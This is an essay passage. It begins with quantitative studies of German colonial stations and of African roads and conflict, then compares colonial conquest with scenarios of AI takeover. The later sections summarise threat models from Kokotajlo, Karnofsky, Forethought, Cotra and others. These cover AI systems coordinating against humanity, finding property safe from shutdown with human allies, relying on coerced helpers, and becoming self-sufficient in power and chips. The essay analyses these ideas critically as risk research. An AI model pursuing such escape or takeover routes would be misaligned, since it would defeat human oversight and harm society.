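Pierskalla and his co-authors measured the state's presence directly by dividing German East Africa into 450 squares, each 50 km across, and recording which had a government station in each year from 1890 to 1909. Herbst's argument suggests that stations should have spread outwards from the coast, where they were cheapest to supply. Pierskalla's team instead expected the Germans to favour places where people had fought them or where a station would fill a gap in the network.

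They measured the second factor by how much a new station would reduce the total distance from all squares to their nearest stations. Suppose five places stand in a row, 50 km apart, with a station at the first. The distances total 500 km. A new station at the second place would reduce the total by 200 km, but one at the fourth would reduce it by 350 km, so the fourth has a higher "territorial control value".

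They took the battles from a list by Ernst Nigmann, a former Schutztruppe officer, and located 166 of its 235 entries. The table shows how the chance of having a station changed when each factor rose by one standard deviation, with the others held at typical values.

| Factor | Change in the chance of a station |
|---|---|
| Nearby battles the year before | +6.9 points |
| Distance from the border | +6.4 points |
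| Population density | +6.0 points |
| Length of roads | +5.3 points |
| Territorial control value | +4.5 points |
| Local men in the colonial army | −6.9 points |

Suitability for cotton or rubber made no clear difference. Nigmann also gave reasons for 35 of the 81 stations, and the main one was to pacify a particular area or people. The last row of the table fits the argument about intermediaries, because the Germans built fewer stations among peoples who supplied them with soldiers. They also built fewer among peoples with strong central rulers. Among these peoples, past fighting was less likely to lead to a new station, perhaps because a ruler could make an agreement and enforce it.

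The result for gaps in the network is less secure than it looks. The estimated chance of a station rises from about 2 per cent at the lowest control value to about 88 per cent at the highest. But once a square has a station, Pierskalla and colleagues fix its control value at the level it had before the station existed, while the values of empty squares keep falling as stations appear around them. After a few years, the squares with stations would tend to have higher values even if the Germans had chosen the sites at random. The result does hold in some tests that follow the same square over time, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the estimate suggests.

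The battle result has the opposite weakness. It is strong when they compare different squares but is not statistically significant when they follow the same square over time. To rule out that plans for a station provoked the fighting, they also predicted battles from older facts about each people, such as whether its villages were fortified. This works only if fortified villages affected where the Germans built solely through the battles, but an officer choosing a site would surely have noticed them.

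The study does not include railways as a factor, but it still bears on the claim because the Germans put stations in remote places long before trains could reach them. But a station did not amount to control. Liwale, which counted as a station in 1905, had eight men and fell in two days. Stations generally collected tax only within two days' march. At 20 km a day, 81 stations would have reached about 400,000 square kilometres, or about two-fifths of the colony, even if their areas did not overlap. Herbst was probably wrong about where the Germans went, but right that they governed little once they got there.

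### Roads that help both sides

Historians of colonial railways usually assume that better transport strengthens the government. Müller-Crepon, Hunziker and Cederman (2021), in *Roads to Rule, Roads to Rebel*, tested this assumption on independent African states, using road maps from 1966 and records of fighting from 1997 to 2016. They argue that a road from the capital helps the government, while roads within a region help local leaders to organise against it. For each ethnic group they calculated

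relational state capacity = (1 + average hours between members) ÷ (1 + average hours from the capital)

A group whose members live three hours apart on average and nine hours from the capital has a score of 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A trunk road that cuts the journey from the capital to four hours doubles the score to 0.8. Local roads that instead bring members within an hour of each other halve the original score to 0.2.

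Müller-Crepon and colleagues compared groups within the same country and year, allowing for distance, terrain and population. Because governments may build roads in response to unrest, the researchers also used a computer to design a new road network for each country. Each network had the same total length as the real one and was laid out to shorten journeys between people, based on estimates of where they lived in 1880. The table shows what happened when relational state capacity was 10 per cent lower.

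| Outcome | With the real roads of 1966 | With the computer-designed network |
|---|---|---|
| Active armed groups | +1.8% | +3.7% |
| Fights between armed groups | +1.4% | +2.7% |
| Fights with the government | +1.3% | +1.3%, less certain |

These effects are modest. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the score is up to 350 per cent higher in the west than in the Kivus, in the east, where rebel groups have fought for years. Müller-Crepon and his co-authors say this difference is associated with 60 per cent fewer armed groups. But their model works in proportions, so a score 4.5 times as high implies a fall of only about 23 per cent where armed groups are numerous (4.5 to the power −0.174 is 0.77). The population estimates for 1880 are also a weak point because they rely partly on much later data that past wars may have affected.

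Colonial railways favoured the government more than these roads did. A single track from a port shortened the journey for troops but did little to connect neighbouring villages. Officials also decided who boarded a train, while anyone could walk along a road. Headrick's argument may therefore fit railways better than roads, although railway workers later showed by striking that the government's advantage depended on them.

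Other studies of modern roads have also had mixed findings. In *State Reach and Development in Africa since the 1960s*, Müller-Crepon (2021) found that local conditions such as schooling and infant mortality tended to improve when travel times to capitals fell, which suggests that governments do more in places they can reach. Walther, Radil and Thurston report that a disproportionate share of political violence in West Africa between 2000 and 2024 took place near roads. Thurston explains in *New Journal Article and Blog Post on Violence and Roads* that militants travel on roads, attack them and block them at choke points.

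## 2020 to 2026: the comparison with an AI system keeping power

Since 2020, several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have used colonial conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over society against people's will. They write mostly about how a small force wins power, less about how it keeps power, and almost nothing about railways and telegraphs.

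### Conquest as a precedent

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) answered the common objection that a hostile AI system would seem to need god-like technology to defeat the rest of the world, because it would start out in a laboratory with little money and no weapons. Kokotajlo, who warns readers that he is not a historian, offered three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century.

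| Commander | Force at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519 | About 500 men and 13 horses | Took the Aztec capital in 1521, by then with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, 1532 | 168 soldiers | Captured the Inca emperor and later the capital |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 men | Held a chain of strategic ports by 1513 |

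Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. The Spanish and Portuguese also had long practice at conquering strangers and at making and breaking alliances. He concludes that a moderate lead in technology and strategy might be enough for an AI system to take over.

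Readers objected that smallpox explained much of the conquerors' success in the Americas. Kokotajlo first limited his claim to times of chaos, then dropped the limit after reading three histories of the conquests. Albuquerque succeeded without an epidemic, which supports Kokotajlo, but he took ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them. All three men are famous because they won. Their successes can show that such a conquest is possible, which is all Kokotajlo claims, but not how often it would work.

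Holden Karnofsky made a different argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. The AI systems he described are no cleverer than people but far more numerous than any conquistador's army. He supposed that a company trains the first human-level system around 2036. The computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky assumed that the copies work together against humanity and left the reasons for another essay. His argument therefore concerns what they could do, not how likely they are to try.

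*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, includes the Scramble for Africa among many historical parallels. European states divided the continent by negotiating with one another, and the essay suggests that a misaligned superintelligence might treat the whole living world in the same way. It does not explain how these states established control within the borders they had drawn, which took most of them decades.

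These comparisons mention supply and communications only in passing. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés was cut off from resupply while the Aztecs were on home territory. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* mentions the railway stations and telephone exchanges that the Bolsheviks seized in Petrograd in 1917. Allison Stanger, whose argument Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises, warns of the "weaponization of critical infrastructure", but she compares technology companies, not AI systems, with the East India Company. Applying the history of garrisons, railways and telegraphs to AI therefore goes beyond what these writers argue.

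### What they say about keeping power

The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire, which people usually cite for its speed, took forty years to consolidate. Pizarro captured the emperor in 1532, but by Kokotajlo's own summary the Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572. In between, their puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

In a talk in June 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. One reader replied that a newly conquered region should be a burden for about a generation, because it ties down troops and supplies few of its own. Others answered that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, and that the Spanish left local rulers in place and took over existing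 systems of tribute and forced labour. The first reader was only partly persuaded, because Mexico's last native rebellion against European control ended in 1933.

African colonial history supports both sides of this exchange, since the Germans in East Africa relied on local soldiers and chiefs but often quarrelled with the chiefs. It also makes one of Kokotajlo's scenarios more plausible than a war between people and robots. In that scenario, one group of people with AI advisers defeats another, and the advisers then effectively rule, relying on obedient humans to put down revolts.

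Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes rulers who no longer need collaborators. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems loyal to one leader replaced these people, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, and the leader could dismiss even the supporters who helped in the coup. Such a leader might stay in power indefinitely, an outcome often called lock-in. The paper is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, but it adds that if the AI systems secretly had other goals, the leader's rule might last only until the systems took power themselves.

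Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep governments accountable. Binder compares a fully automated country with an oil state, whose rulers can ignore the public. Colonial officials had to deal with villages and chiefs to collect tax, but a government that got its income from machines would have less reason to bargain with anyone.

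AI systems might also gain power without a conquest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces their work in the economy, culture and government, which would weaken voting and consumer choice. On this account, AI systems would already be running the supply lines before anyone questioned who was in control.

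### Electricity, chips and repair

A data centre needs a constant supply of electricity, much as a garrison needs food every day. AI Impacts, a research group that also published Kokotajlo's essay, points out that people run the power plants, so an AI system that killed everyone today would probably doom itself.

The scale of the problem is easy to estimate. Suppose a data centre that uses 100 megawatts loses its connection to the grid and switches to diesel generators, which produce about 4 kWh from a litre of fuel. It needs

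100,000 kW × 24 hours ÷ 4 kWh per litre = 600,000 litres a day

or twenty tanker lorries of 30,000 litres each. The German forts in South West Africa could store a year's food, but a year's diesel for this data centre would fill 7,300 tankers. Solar panels and batteries would remove the need for fuel convoys, but somebody would still have to maintain them.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a milestone in January 2026 that makes this dependence easier to discuss. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. To do this it would have to repair its power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. Later in 2026 she debated the idea with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and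 delivery robots. The table sets out their positions in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be self-sufficient? | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years; median 50 years |
| What holds robots back? | Mainly their control software | Hands, battery life, durability and the cost of repairs |
| Could a few thousand people keep a large AI population running? | Perhaps, with millions of robots | No, because too many jobs need someone on the spot |
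| Could AI run a chip factory without its experts? | Yes, through training on their work and by trial and error | Perhaps only after decades of relearning |

Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra also says that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, although they are not yet very useful. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, factories would have built about ten million robots after ten years and twenty million after eleven. If one robot can replace one person, that is roughly Cotra's timetable.

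As long as production keeps doubling, Lee's worry about durability changes this result less than one might expect. If each robot lasted only a year, about half of all robots ever built would still be working, so the result would come one year later. If each lasted a week, the delay would be about six years. The bigger problem is that nobody would buy robots that lasted only a week, so production would probably not double.

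Binder thinks the machines would be built quickly once AI could do all human cognitive work. Using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts an earlier stage in which AI systems direct human workers and raise output tenfold within a few years.

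Both forecasts are about growth, which does not require independence from people. Binder gives the example of an economy where humans must still do one task in twenty. Workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. But the economy would then need as many workers as it did before automation began. Lee adds that the last jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there.

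British rule in Uganda before the railway shows that a government can survive with an expensive supply line that depends on other people's labour. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical work.

### Copies and messages

The telegraph let a governor send orders in minutes, but the official who received them might disagree, misunderstand or welcome a break in the line. Copies of one AI system would start with the same training, so a central authority might need to supervise them less. They could also replace one another. The Khalifa had no duplicate of Mahmud's army when he lost it at the Atbara, but switching off one copy of a program leaves the others running.

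Similarity can also make an AI system vulnerable, because a million identical copies might all fail in the same way, unlike the scattered groups of the Maji Maji rising. Forethought warns that if one developer's AI designed most of a country's autonomous weapons, a few shared flaws could expose most of them to an attacker.

Writers on AI disagree about how much unity a takeover would need. Karnofsky's case is strongest if AI systems around the world work together, including those that people rely on for help. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could win even while competing with each other, because the conquistadors did. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. But their opponents could not read the Spaniards' letters or close the road between them.

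Participants in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk noted that distance limited older empires, but it would hardly slow messages between computers. Ownership of the network matters more. AI systems that communicate over cables, exchanges and satellites operated by people are closer to Marchand's position at Fashoda than to Kitchener's, because Britain controlled the only wire there. One weakness in the comparison is that Britain lost nothing by delaying French telegrams, while a society that shut down its own networks would also deny them to its banks, hospitals and police.

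### Response time on both sides

Computers could cut two of the three parts of response time, news time and decision time, almost to nothing. Forethought expects advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day.

How much faster decisions help depends on how long movement takes. In the earlier example of a post 200 km from its reserve, an instant decision would have saved only one day in sixteen. An AI system could respond to an attack on its software within seconds, but if a power station needed a part that took six months to arrive, the system would still have to wait almost six months. Faster thinking might eventually produce a better way to make the part, but it would not get the part there that week.

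People trying to stop an AI takeover would also need time to respond, but almost none of it would be spent travelling. Colonial governors had to send troops to places where their opponents already lived, while the engineers who run data centres and power stations already work at those sites. They would lose time recognising what was happening and agreeing on what to do. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but notes that civil wars also have them, and that people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

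### Who owns the line

Colonial governments that lost a line could still call on a base overseas that no African army could attack. They had also built most of the lines themselves. An AI system would begin on computers that companies own, powered by a grid run by other people, who can disconnect them.

The most serious weakness in the comparison with colonial conquest is that an AI system runs on servers that people could shut down. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AI systems could probably find some property safe from shutdown, perhaps with the help of human allies. He admits that his scenarios are speculative. Even if he is right, such a place would be more like an inland fort than an overseas base, because electricity and spare parts would still have to reach it from outside.

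Kokotajlo's examples give some support to Karnofsky's view. Cortés destroyed his own ships and won with little help from Spain, so a conqueror can manage without a secure base. But his men could eat their allies' food, and farmers grew food nearly everywhere. An AI system would need allies with power stations and advanced chips. Such allies are much rarer and easier for a government to watch.

Owners may also be unwilling to use the switch. Binder argues that a country that gave up automated industry would fall behind one that kept it, and that a two-year lead would mean four times the production. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way. If one did, and AI systems controlled its factories and power stations, these could become the secure base that the systems now lack.

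OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within five days. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* treats this as an example of how formal authority can fail, and as a small preview of an AI system that has become too important to remove. But Altman returned largely because more than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign. The case therefore also shows how much power people have when an organisation cannot run without them, as the railwaymen of French West Africa found in 1947.

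Like those railwaymen, people whose labour kept an AI system running might be able to bargain with it but not remove it, and their position would weaken as machines took over their jobs. Cotra thinks the risk changes sharply once only a few thousand or a few hundred people are needed, because a small group of willing or coerced helpers could then keep the system running. She wants researchers to map the whole chain from mines to data centres and track the answer to the question, "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?"
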